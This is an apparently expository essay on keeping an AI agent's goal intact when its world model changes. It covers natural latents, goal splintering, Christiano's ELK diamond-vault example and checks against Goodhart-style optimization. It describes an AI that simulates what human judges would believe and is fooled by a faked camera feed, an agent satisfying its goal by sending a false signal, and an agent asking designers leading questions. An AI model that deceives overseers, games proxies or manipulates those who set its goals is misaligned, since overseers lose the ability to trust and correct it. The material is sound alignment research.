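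### What natural latents leave unproved

The theorems assume that both models assign the same probabilities to the observables. A better model usually replaces an old one because its predictions differ, so the agent has to choose observables that the old model already predicted well. For diamond, these might be ordinary measurements of two pieces of the same crystal rather than the results of nuclear experiments. Bob's latents must also account, at least approximately, for everything that links the two observables, so the guarantee might not cover a single variable taken from a model that spreads that explanation over many variables.

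A pair of observables may have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observables share a quantity that each of them determines and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect approximate natural latents in practice, such as children learning words from a few examples and separately trained neural networks developing similar internal representations. These observations suggest that concepts often converge, but they don't establish that any particular network represents diamond by a natural latent.

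The paper requires each observable to determine the latent's value, at least approximately. An earlier version used a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which covers more cases but gives weaker guarantees. In the accompanying post, *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, one of the stricter kind does too. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the question is still open.

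The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. It doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be, and the agents still have to find out which variables in their models it connects.

The theorem also applies only to a fixed probability distribution, but an agent that pursues a goal changes what it observes. Suppose one new model contains the door, and another contains only the signal on a cable that feeds both cameras. While nobody interferes, the signal matches the door and either latent explains why the cameras agree, so both models translate "the door is shut" correctly. But an agent that uses the second model can satisfy its goal by sending a false signal down the cable.

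### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in comments on the Arbital article that the difficulty comes from how the example specifies the goal. The article warns that an agent told to consult its programmers might lose track of what a programmer is when its theory of physics changes. Christiano replies that the agent would learn the concept "programmer" from its perceptions, and that nobody would define it by pointing at part of a fixed ontology. The agent could relearn the concept the same way under a new theory, but he thinks it more likely that its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics.

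In a second comment, six months and several discussions later, he says this is still a serious concern and reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently reached the same view. He suggests that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. He writes that everyone agrees this approach is a dead end for human values, and that to him it looks almost as hopeless for diamond.

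He also accepts in his comments that getting an agent to care about things in the world seems to be a real problem, but he objects to this way of describing and attacking it. He adds that everyone he had asked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, and that he knew of no public account of it. Nobody replies to him in the comments. The article contains a partial answer, since defining diamond as the cause of labelled pictures is a way of learning the concept from perceptions. His objection is therefore stronger against AIXI-atomic than against the article as a whole.

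Christiano's own later work gives a reason to doubt that a learned concept adjusts in the right way. He and his colleagues study how to train an AI to report what it knows about things that people cannot see. ARC, the research centre that published their report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls it closely related to ontology identification.

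In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The people's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The AI's model has a variable for every point in space. People train the AI to answer questions about the diamond, using only cases where they are sure of the answer.

Training could produce what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, an AI that works out the diamond's location from its own variables. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers throughout training if the people are always right. They differ when a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it.

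Christiano and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity may not select the translator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The simulator's size depends only on that human model, while the translator can grow as the AI's model moves further from human concepts. The translator may become the more complicated of the two if layers such as molecules, atoms and fields separate the AI's model from a human model of rigid bodies. The researchers admit that this example is not realistic, but they expect other kinds of mismatch to have the same effect. They are also unsure how much of their larger problem comes from ontology identification, and say it could be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

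Christiano's objection still holds when the agent's model of physics changes. The discovery of nuclei would not confuse an agent that had learned to find diamond itself, or one that had learned to find "what people would call diamond". But the second agent would be satisfied with a convincing fake. Learning a concept from examples can therefore protect a goal against new physics and still leave open which concept the agent has learned.

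In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this. Suppose the people or programs that judge the AI's answers are always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the judges instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the judges instead make mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every agent that performs as well as possible simulates the judges. The first result establishes only a risk, and it doesn't cover methods that inspect an agent's internal workings.

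These results do not depend on any change of ontology. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the world have the same variables, and they leave open what an honest answer would be when a question concerns a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model. The reverse can also happen, as with AIXI-atomic, whose model contains the variable although nothing in the world literally matches it.

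## Deciding cases the old goal never classified

Even a correct translation map can leave the people who set the goal with something to decide. Sometimes an old goal state splits into new states that they never compared, because the old model treated them as one. Suppose the corridor's door turns out to have a lock, so that "shut" splits into "locked" and "unlocked". The pullback, which is the set of new states that map into the old goal, contains both, but the old goal is no evidence that both are equally good. In other cases, a new state has no old counterpart. For example, the old model allowed the door to be only open or shut, and a door that is ajar is neither.

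The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson draw the same distinction for beliefs in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. They imagine someone deciding whether to see a film that might be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If it occurs to this person that the language might be easy or difficult, each of the four possibilities splits in two, which is refinement. If it occurs to them that the film might be a drama, they add new possibilities, which is expansion.

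The same discovery can split old outcomes or add new ones, depending on what the old model assumed. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who plans to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus, then realises that the moth might itself become a pest. If her old model did not specify whether the moth would become a pest, the discovery splits its outcomes. If she had assumed that it would not, the discovery adds new ones. Similarly, an old door sensor that reported "shut" whenever the door was not fully open had already classified an ajar door, but one that reported "shut" only when the latch clicked had not.

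### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Ordinary carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons. A carbon-14 nucleus has two more neutrons, so it is heavier, but the atom forms the same chemical bonds. Yudkowsky's statement of the diamond problem counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon. An agent whose goal mentions only classical atoms was never given that rule, so after it learns about neutrons it has to decide whether carbon-14 is carbon.

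The pullback's answer depends on how someone built the map. A chemist in 1900 could recognise carbon by its bonds or by its atomic weight of about 12, and the two tests agreed on every ordinary sample. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but weighs about as much as nitrogen. A map that matches atoms by their bonds therefore includes it in a goal about carbon, while one that matches them by weight excludes it.

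Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning something we should care about as we care about people. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but once we learn that minds have parts, we can describe a creature that has only some of them. In Yudkowsky's description, a chimpanzee has a brain built much like ours but with a smaller frontal cortex, and it can plan and feel empathy but has no recursive language. People who agree on these facts still have to decide which combinations of parts matter to them. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions makes that decision, perhaps without noticing.

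Redrawing a category can thus settle a question of value, and Yudkowsky warns that the considerations involved may be arbitrarily complicated. The comparison between carbon-14 and chimpanzees shows why learning more about neutrons would not tell the agent whether to count carbon-14. The stakes differ, though, because only about one natural carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14. An agent that wrongly leaves it out loses almost nothing, while a wrong decision about chimpanzees affects every chimpanzee.

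Yudkowsky suggests that researchers may need to isolate a formal part of the problem. They could ask how an agent would carry "carbon" over to carbon-12 if no other isotope existed, and how it would recognise doubtful cases and ask about them.

### States with no old counterpart

If the door can be open, ajar or shut, the corridor has 30 states. Twenty match old states, and the ten ajar ones are new. The agent can still classify seven of the ten as outside the goal, because the goal requires x to be at least 7 and the position variable has not changed. Only (7, ajar), (8, ajar) and (9, ajar) remain undecided.

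These three states match no old state, so a program that computes the pullback of G will leave them out, and it would also leave them out of the pullback of the non-goal states. Whether the goal includes them can then depend on how it happens to be worded. "The door is shut" and "the door is not open" describe the same region in the old model, but only the second is true of a door that is ajar. "Not" translates safely only when the map covers every new state. The agent should therefore compute both pullbacks and treat any state in neither as undecided until something else settles it.

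The purpose of the goal can sometimes settle such a case. If the door was meant to keep the heat in, an ajar door does not meet the goal. But the goal region does not record its purpose, so somebody has to supply it.

A designer can also set a default in advance, such as counting every unlisted state as a failure. This prevents an agent from exploiting a gap in the list, but it can make the goal unreachable. If the door has warped and no longer closes fully, the agent can't reach any state that counts as success, even though a nearly closed door might have satisfied everyone.

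### Noticing that a goal has become ambiguous

AI safety researchers use the term "model splintering" for cases where a concept or reward that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a more detailed one. Like de Blanc's method for utility functions, the formal version gives each new situation the reward of the old situation it maps to. But the map might not cover every new situation, so several reward functions can agree on the situations it covers and disagree on the rest.

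Suppose a robot gets a reward for counting objects in a factory where every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. "Count the red objects" and "count the cubes" give the same total until a blue cube arrives. The reward has splintered if two simple ways of carrying it over give noticeably different results in the situations the robot now faces. The corridor goal could splinter in the same way. If the old door locked itself whenever it shut, "shut" and "locked" always agreed, but the door can be shut and unlocked once someone fits a lock that has to be turned by hand.

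The words "simple" and "noticeably" keep this definition from applying too widely. If complicated versions were allowed, every goal would splinter, because somebody can always invent a version that makes an exception for one particular object. If the smallest difference mattered, a single odd object among a billion ordinary ones would be enough to splinter a goal. Neither word has an exact threshold, so splintering is a matter of degree.

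The definition is still useful because an agent can act more cautiously, or ask for help, when the ways of carrying over its goal begin to disagree. It can ignore disagreements about situations it will never meet. For example, if a spring always pulls the door fully shut, nobody needs to decide whether ajar counts as shut.

The agent should make this comparison with the model in which it first learned the goal, because intermediate steps can hide the ambiguity. Suppose the robot moves to a larger factory while it still records only colour. Its reward becomes "count the red objects", with no competing interpretation. When it later starts to record shape as well, that reward still looks unambiguous. A direct comparison with the first factory would have shown that colour and shape fitted its experience equally well.

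Doubtful cases can also arise when the model has not changed. A program that has seen only black cats and white dogs may learn to tell them apart by colour. It will then call a white cat a dog, even though its variables have not changed. An agent that looks for ambiguity only when its variables change would miss this case.

### Four ways to decide

The simplest policy is to count everything in the pullback as success. This needs no further information and preserves every classification the old goal made. It works well if the new distinction is irrelevant to the goal, as when the agent splits each cell in half. It is risky if the distinction matters, because an efficient agent will reach the goal in whichever way takes the least effort. If locking the door takes an extra step, the agent will leave it unlocked, even if the designers wanted it locked.

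A more cautious agent counts a state as meeting the goal only if every plausible reading of the goal includes it. This applies the inner reading to interpretations instead of blocks. A locked door is also shut, so it satisfies someone who wanted it locked and someone who only wanted it shut. This policy is safe as long as the correct reading is among those considered. But adding a reading can shrink the region and never enlarges it, and a far-fetched reading can leave it empty. If the designers might have wanted the door unlocked so that people could escape a fire, no state satisfies every reading.

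An agent can instead weight the readings by their probability and maximise the expected result. It then always has something to aim for, and unlikely readings have little influence. However, it treats a doubtful success as a fraction of a certain one. Suppose a material has a 0.6 chance of counting as diamond, and the agent can make two tonnes of it with the resources needed for one tonne of undisputed diamond. The doubtful material scores 1.2 against 1, so the agent makes only that, despite a 40% chance that all of it is worthless.

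Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of optimising such a mixture, especially when different readings call for different strategies. The article does not develop the argument, but the diamond example suggests that a single answer could remove the risk before the agent commits its resources. Under the other three policies, the agent learns nothing more about what the designers want. However, asking takes time, and the designers may disagree or have no opinion.

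### Is a shut door good enough?

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the designers meant "locked" and a 0.4 chance that any shut door would do. Locking takes one extra step, and missing the intended goal is as bad as taking 20 extra steps. These figures and the variations on them below are illustrative. Leaving the door unlocked has an expected loss of 0.6 × 20 = 12 steps, while locking it takes 1 step and satisfies both readings, so the agent should lock it.

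More generally, let p be the chance that "locked" was meant, c the cost of locking, L the loss from missing the goal and q the cost of asking. If c is less than L and the answer is reliable, the expected costs are

- pL for ignoring the distinction;
- c for locking the door without asking;
- q + pc for asking and then locking only if necessary.

Locking is better than ignoring the distinction whenever p is greater than c/L, which is 0.05 with the original figures. The agent therefore doesn't need an accurate estimate of p. Locking is still better whether p is 0.2 or 0.9. Asking is better than locking only if q is less than (1 − p)c, or 0.4 of a step, so it isn't worth asking a question to save a single step.

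The table shows how changes to the figures affect the choice, with a cost of 2 for asking.

| Situation | Ignore | Lock | Ask | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 12 | 1 | 2.6 | lock |
| Locking costs 10 | 12 | 10 | 8 | ask |
| "Locked" has a chance of only 0.04 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.04 | ignore |
| The door must be either locked or unlocked | 12 | 9 | 2.6 | ask |

In the last row, there is a 0.4 chance that the designers need the door unlocked, for example as a fire exit. The expected penalty for locking it is then one step plus 0.4 × 20, or 9 in total. Locking was originally a good choice because it satisfied both readings. When no action does that, asking becomes much more valuable.

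The old goal does not include these figures. A goal region specifies which states count as success, but not how many steps are worth taking to avoid a mistake. An agent that invents a value for L makes another decision for the designers.

### Finding the people to ask

An agent can't ask its programmers about an unclassified case if it loses track of what a programmer is when its model of physics changes. Arbital considers two ways to specify the programmers. One is to define a query by sensory data, such as whatever arrives through a certain webcam, but this risks the same failure as rewarding an agent for pictures of diamonds. The other is to describe the programmers more generally, so that the agent can still find them after somebody replaces the webcam. The agent then has to carry the term "programmer" over to its new model as well.

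The article suggests that a description such as "the agents that caused the AI's code" might still identify the right people after the model changes. Yudkowsky advises designers to record that the system depends on this identification, whichever method they choose.

Mistakes here reduce the value of asking. In the earlier case, locking takes 10 steps and asking takes 8 in total. If one answer in five is wrong, perhaps because the agent has sometimes found the wrong people, the expected total for asking rises to 10 steps. The agent would then do equally well to lock the door without asking.

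An agent may also prefer one answer to another. If the designers reply that any shut door will do, the agent saves the effort of locking it, so it might ask a leading question. The Arbital article leaves open the problem of showing that an agent has no incentive to influence how its goal is identified. Under a related proposal, the agent would treat the boundaries of its goal as a historical fact that its later actions cannot change. An answer obtained by manipulation would then be poor evidence about what the designers meant, and the agent would gain nothing from it.

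That proposal suits the door case better than the carbon-14 case. The designers may well have had a locked door in mind, in which case the 0.6 is a probability about what they actually intended. If they had never heard of neutrons, they had no intention about carbon-14 for the agent to discover. When the agent asks them, they make a new decision, which the agent must neither influence nor misreport.

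### What decision theory settles

Decision theory usually starts from a given list of states and outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage called such a simplified picture a "small world", and the editorial *A model is a model* applies the phrase to all models because each one simplifies a more complex reality. A state in Savage's small world stands for many states of a larger one, as a block does, so it might split when the agent learns more. The split does not determine how much each part is worth.

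The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule does link the value of a whole to the values of its parts. As Steele and Stefánsson explain, the expected utility of a claim about the world is the average utility of the different ways it can be true, weighted by their probabilities. For the door,

U(shut) = P(locked | shut) · U(locked) + P(unlocked | shut) · U(unlocked).

Suppose "shut" is worth 10 and half of all shut doors are locked. "Locked" and "unlocked" could be worth 10 each, or 20 and 0, but they cannot both be worth less than 10. If nobody ever locked the door, "locked" has a weight of zero, so the rule fixes the value of "unlocked" at 10 and leaves the value of "locked" undetermined.

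For a goal region, Jeffrey's rule implies that the agent should count everything in the pullback, provided that "shut" keeps its old value after the designers learn about the lock. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose that the agent is already in cells 7 to 9. If "shut" is still worth 1 and both kinds of shut door have some probability, both must be worth 1, because any failure would lower the average. But the rule only relates the values that someone holds at one time, so the designers can still decide that "shut" was worth less than they had thought.

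In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø study what should stay the same when a person's list of possibilities grows. They define a state by what each available act would lead to, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises this to 3² = 9, and five of those have no old counterpart. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two. Their framework therefore covers both the addition of new states and the splitting of old ones.

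Karni and Vierø prove, from axioms about consistent choice, that the old states keep their relative probabilities when an agent adds a new one. Suppose an agent thought a door was shut with probability 0.75 and open with probability 0.25, and now gives "ajar" a probability of 0.2. The probability of "shut" becomes 0.6 and that of "open" becomes 0.2, so "shut" is still three times as likely as "open". The theory does not determine the 0.2 given to "ajar", and Karni and Vierø point out that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine a starting probability either.

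Their rule for values is that a person's ranking of gambles over the old consequences does not change. The new utility function can then agree with the old one on every old consequence, but the rule does not determine the value of a new one, such as an ajar door. The rule also helps little if "locked" and "unlocked" replace "shut" as consequences, because it covers only consequences that are in both the old and new sets.

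Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the approach to discoveries that rule out states that used to be possible, as when the agent learns that the door has warped. Karni and Vierø (2014) extend it to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine and who assign a utility to those unknown consequences. A designer does something similar for a goal by counting every unlisted state as a failure.

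Steele and Stefánsson deny that rational people must keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. In their film example, it occurs to someone that the language could be easy or difficult, and they expect it to be easy because they think the cinema's owner is simple-minded. They associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before. In the corridor, learning that the door has a lock might similarly make the agent more confident that it will find the door shut. An agent that automatically kept its old ratios would ignore this evidence.

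Steele and Stefánsson take a person's basic ends as given and leave the analysis of those ends to others, but they defend a principle about changes in preference called Preference Awareness Reflection. Under this principle, if the only thing that will happen between now and some later time is that you become aware of more possibilities, you should not expect to rank two actions differently then than you do now. Their reason is that your later self would be just as rational and aware of more, so you should already defer to the ranking you expect that self to have. They set aside experiences that would change a person's fundamental values.

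The principle applies when designers expect new distinctions but cannot yet describe them. If they expect to prefer a revisable goal to a permanent one later, they should prefer the revisable one now. Once the lock has been discovered, the principle lets them either value locked and unlocked doors equally or require the door to be locked.

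## Checking the re-expressed goal and keeping it stable over many changes

Once the designers have settled the doubtful cases, the agent has a goal region defined on its new states. Before the agent acts on this region, somebody should compare it with the old goal. Four checks are useful, listed here roughly in order of effort.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classify recorded situations under both goals | a wrong formula or threshold in familiar states | errors in states that nobody recorded |
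| Act then translate, and translate then act | a map that does not fit how the world changes | lost variables, swapped look-alikes, maps fitted too freely |
| Carry out a plan for the new goal in the most detailed model | false success where the plan ends | a goal that is too narrow, errors on other routes |
| Prove soundness, if the map is logical | any false success that the theories allow | a goal that is too narrow, errors in the theories |

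### Comparing recorded situations

Suppose a programmer translates the goal for the two-room corridor but leaves out the room number. Any record of cells 2 to 4 with the door shut exposes the mistake, because it satisfies the new goal but not the old one.

The records should contain separate measurements of the old and new variables. If a program computes the new values from the old ones using the map under test, the comparison can reveal a mistake in the goal's formula but not in the map.

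Agreement between the old and new goals needs to be counted separately for goal and non-goal records. If the old goal holds in only 1% of the records, a new goal that accepts nothing still agrees with it 99% of the time. Even perfect agreement doesn't rule out errors. If the two goals disagree in 1% of situations, 300 random records have about a 5% chance of showing no disagreement. Dong and colleagues note a similar limit in an earlier program that learned abstractions from sample tasks and guaranteed soundness only for those tasks.

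### Acting and translating in either order

The next check compares two ways of computing the state that follows an action, expressed in the old model. The first carries out the action in the new model and then translates the resulting state into the old one. The second translates the starting state and then carries out the action in the old model. If the map fits both models, the results agree.

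Suppose the map for the two-room corridor wrongly sends cell 9, the last cell of room 1, to x = 0. Stepping right from cell 8 and then translating gives 0, while translating first and then stepping right gives 9. Comparing the two results can reveal the mistake even if the agent has never visited cell 9, because the check uses the models instead of records.

*Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) applies the check to causal models, where the action is an intervention that sets a variable. Each route gives a probability distribution over outcomes, and the error is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two, which is 0 if they are identical. The overall error is the largest over the interventions considered. In the paper's example, replacing one laboratory's model of smoking and lung cancer with a simpler one gives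 an error of about 0.385. Replacing the laboratory's model with a one-state model gives an error of 0, although the one-state model carries no information.

Dropping the door variable from the corridor also gives an error of 0. Stepping right changes the position the same way with or without the variable, and toggling the door changes nothing once the variable is gone. Both routes therefore always agree, but the model without a door cannot express G.

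Zennaro and colleagues also define a measure that does detect this loss. It translates the coarse result back into the detailed model and compares it with what happens there. Toggling at (8, open) leads to (8, shut), but the model without a door gives only "cell 8", which translates back to open or shut with equal probability. The distance between the two results is about 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zennaro and colleagues caution that such an even split may have no physical meaning. De Blanc's round trips between his two corridors detect the same kind of loss. A more direct remedy is to require the two routes to agree on membership of G as well.

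A map that swaps two identical rooms passes the check, and a map that is too flexible can pass it too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies maps from neural networks to simple algorithms. The researchers replace part of a network's internal state with the value that another input would have produced, then test whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be any function. In their experiments, language models with random weights passed this test 100% of the time on a task of identifying the right person in a sentence, even though untrained models cannot do that task.

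Allowing only linear maps avoids this result but assumes that networks encode information linearly. A designer should therefore decide which kinds of map to allow before fitting one. A useful control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained model. If that map also passes the check, passing is not evidence that the original map is right.

### Carrying out a plan

To check the new goal, the agent plans for it, and a program runs the plan in the most detailed model available and tests whether the final state satisfies the old goal. CEGAR tests its coarse plans in much the same way. With paired cells and the outer reading, a plan from (0, shut) ends in cell 6 and fails the check. From (9, open), the agent only has to toggle the door, so the plan ends in (9, shut) and passes. Because the result can depend on the starting state, the check should cover many of them.

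A goal that is too narrow always passes the check. Under the inner reading, every successful plan ends in cell 8 or 9, so the check doesn't reveal that the new goal leaves out cell 7. To catch this, the agent can plan for the old goal in the detailed model and test whether the final state satisfies the new goal. A plan from (0, shut) then ends in (7, shut), which the inner reading excludes.

### Proving soundness automatically

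When a logical mapping links the two models, a program may be able to prove that the high-level model is a sound abstraction, so that high-level plans for the goal also work in the detailed model. Banihashemi and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for soundness. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) gives such conditions for plans that must work across many tasks, then derives a simpler test that a theorem prover can run.

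Their exact characterization has eight conditions. Some concern whether low-level programs terminate, which no algorithm can decide in general. The simpler test therefore assumes that every high-level action has one definite outcome and that the program carrying it out contains no loops. The theorem prover then has to establish four things:

1. The low-level starting facts imply the translated high-level starting facts.
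2. Each action's program can run exactly when the action's translated precondition holds.
3. Running the program changes the low-level facts as the high-level theory predicts.
4. The translated high-level goal implies the low-level goal.

One of their examples is much like Fang and colleagues' blocks problem, in which the high-level theory counts the blocks above a particular block. For the fourth task, the prover has to show that this block has nothing on it whenever the count is 0. The proof covers towers of any height, which no set of recorded cases could do.

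Cui and colleagues tested the method on seven domains, including moving balls between rooms and walking to the corner of a grid. Their program verified all seven abstractions, in 3.5 to 10.2 seconds each. The tests did not include a faulty abstraction, so they don't show how useful the program is for diagnosing mistakes.

The program returns "True", "False" or "Unknown". "True" means it proved soundness, but "False" doesn't prove unsoundness, because the four tasks are sufficient but not necessary for soundness. The user must also supply facts that hold in every reachable state. If these are too weak, a proof can fail because of a state the agent could never reach.

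The goal test checks only that the new goal implies the original goal, so it accepts a goal that is too narrow. In the corridor, "x is at least 8 and the door is shut" would pass. So would a contradictory goal, since a contradiction implies everything. A designer can close this gap by also using the prover to check whether the low-level goal implies the translated high-level goal, as Dong and colleagues' definition of soundness requires.

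### States that an optimizing agent seeks out

Suppose all the records in the corridor come from people who always walked to the end wall before shutting the door. The only recorded state with a shut door is then (9, shut). With paired cells, the outer reading agrees with the old goal on every record. But an agent starting from (0, open) can reach the new goal in 7 actions by stopping in cell 6, while the old goal takes 8, so it takes the shorter route and fails the old goal every time.

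The records depend on what people happened to do, whereas the agent looks for the easiest state to reach that the new goal accepts. A state that the goal accepts by mistake is often easier to reach than a real success. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as extremal Goodhart, a form of Goodhart's law in which optimization leads outside the range where a measure and the true goal agree. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem, so tests with a weaker agent do not establish that a stronger one is safe.

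For goals measured by a number, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the number and the true goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. It distinguishes a weak law, under which too much optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops this approach without assuming independence. Ordinary records rarely include such large errors. If a mistake affects one situation in 10,000, a thousand random records have about a 90% chance of missing it.

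In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the true reward did not rise steadily as an agent optimized a learned substitute harder. Simple random error would not explain this. The paper shows that if the substitute is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, the true reward always rises with the substitute.

A better test is to search for the mistakes that an optimizer would find. A planner can look for the easiest state to reach that the new goal accepts and the old goal rejects. In this case, that state is (6, shut). The designers should repeat the search whenever the agent's planning improves or its actions change.

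If the search is too large to finish, the agent can optimize less. *Embedded Agency* discusses quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random from the best fraction f of a trusted range of options. If the average error over the range is at most c, the expected error of the choice is at most c/f. For example, if at most one trusted plan in 1,000 ends in a false success, choosing at random from the best 1% limits the chance of a false success to 10%. Choosing from the best 0.1% gives no protection, because the bound reaches 100%. Someone still has to supply the trusted range, and an agent that redesigns itself has no special reason to keep the restriction.

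### How a goal drifts

A series of translations can lead the agent away from the original goal even if each one is correct for the version it started from. This example uses only the states with the door shut, where the goal is cells 7, 8 and 9. The agent first pairs the cells as 0–1, 2–3 and so on. It later restores the ten cells, then pairs them as 1–2, 3–4 and so on up to 7–8, leaving 0 and 9 alone. Each time, it translates the goal from the previous version.

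| Grouping | Inner reading, from last version | Outer reading, from last version | Inner reading, from original | Outer reading, from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate cells | 7–9 | 7–9 | 7–9 | 7–9 |
| Pairs starting at 0 | 8–9 | 6–9 | 8–9 | 6–9 |
| Pairs starting at 1 | 9 | 5–9 | 7–9 | 7–9 |
| Pairs starting at 0 again | none | 4–9 | 8–9 | 6–9 |

After the second pairing, the inner reading has shrunk from 3 cells to 1 and the outer reading has grown to 5. The second pairing can express the original goal exactly, as the pair 7–8 plus cell 9, but the agent had kept only the approximate goal, so restoring the ten cells before this pairing did not help. If the agent keeps alternating between the two pairings, the outer reading grows by one cell each time and covers the whole corridor after seven changes.

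*Double Successive Rough Set Approximations* (Gopaulsingh, 2016) studies this effect in Pawlak's theory. The result can depend on the order of the groupings and can be coarser than either grouping gives alone. If the agent had started with the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and so on, it would have lost nothing at that step. The other pairing would then have given an inner reading of 2 cells and an outer reading of 4, instead of 1 and 5.

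The remedy is to keep the original statement of the goal and the chain of maps, and to translate from the original each time. The chain has to record that the restored cells are the original cells. If it records only that the pair 6–7 was split into cells 6 and 7, the translation still passes through the merged pair and again loses the distinction between the two cells.

Keeping the chain also makes mistakes easier to repair, because the agent can correct an error in an early map and recompute the current goal. The agent should store the designers' later decisions as well, such as whether an ajar door counts as shut, because the original statement does not contain them.

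Drift does not occur when each grouping only merges blocks of the previous one. Suppose the agent merges the pairs 0–1, 2–3 and so on into 0–3, 4–7 and 8–9. Translating through the pairs gives an inner reading of 8–9 and an outer reading of 4–9, the same as translating directly from the original. The larger blocks are less precise, but the intermediate step adds no further loss.

Gopaulsingh states this equality for the outer reading. It also holds for the inner reading, for which the paper gives only an inclusion. If a large block lies wholly inside the goal, so does every smaller block within it. The first inner reading therefore keeps all those smaller blocks, and the second keeps the large block.

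### When nobody can measure the original variables

Suppose a technician replaces the corridor's position sensor with one that reports only pairs of cells. The agent can still translate the original goal, because it has the definition of G and the map from cells to pairs. But it can no longer check that map against new measurements. The designers should therefore run both sensors together before removing the old one and keep the results, especially those from states near the edge of the goal.

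Sometimes the agent can compare a new model only with the one just before it. It may then miss a large total error because the error at each step is small. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give the example of a room with two air conditioners, whose influence they remove from the model one at a time. With both set to 100, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between successive models' temperature predictions is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. Between the original and final models it is 1.52, far more than the two steps' sum of 0.61. They prove that the divergence at each step can be arbitrarily small while the overall divergence is arbitrarily large.

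Rischel and Weichwald propose a measure of error for which the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors from each step. In the same example, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37. An agent can use such a measure to limit the total error even if it can no longer consult the original model. The limit covers the goal only if the comparison includes whether the goal holds.

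For a goal region, the agent can add up rates of disagreement instead. If one translation disagrees with the original on at most 1% of a fixed set of situations, and the next disagrees with that translation on at most 2%, the latest version disagrees with the original on at most 3%. The agent can ask the designers for help once the sum reaches a limit they set. As with any test on recorded cases, this limit may not hold for situations outside the set, and the agent may seek those out.

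The inner and outer readings remain valid bounds even after drift, as long as the maps are correct. After the second pairing in the drift example, the agent still knows that cell 9 meets the goal and that cells 0 to 4 do not, so it can safely aim for cell 9. Once the inner reading is empty, the agent has no certain target and should ask the designers to restate the goal in variables it can measure. Later translations should start from the restated goal.
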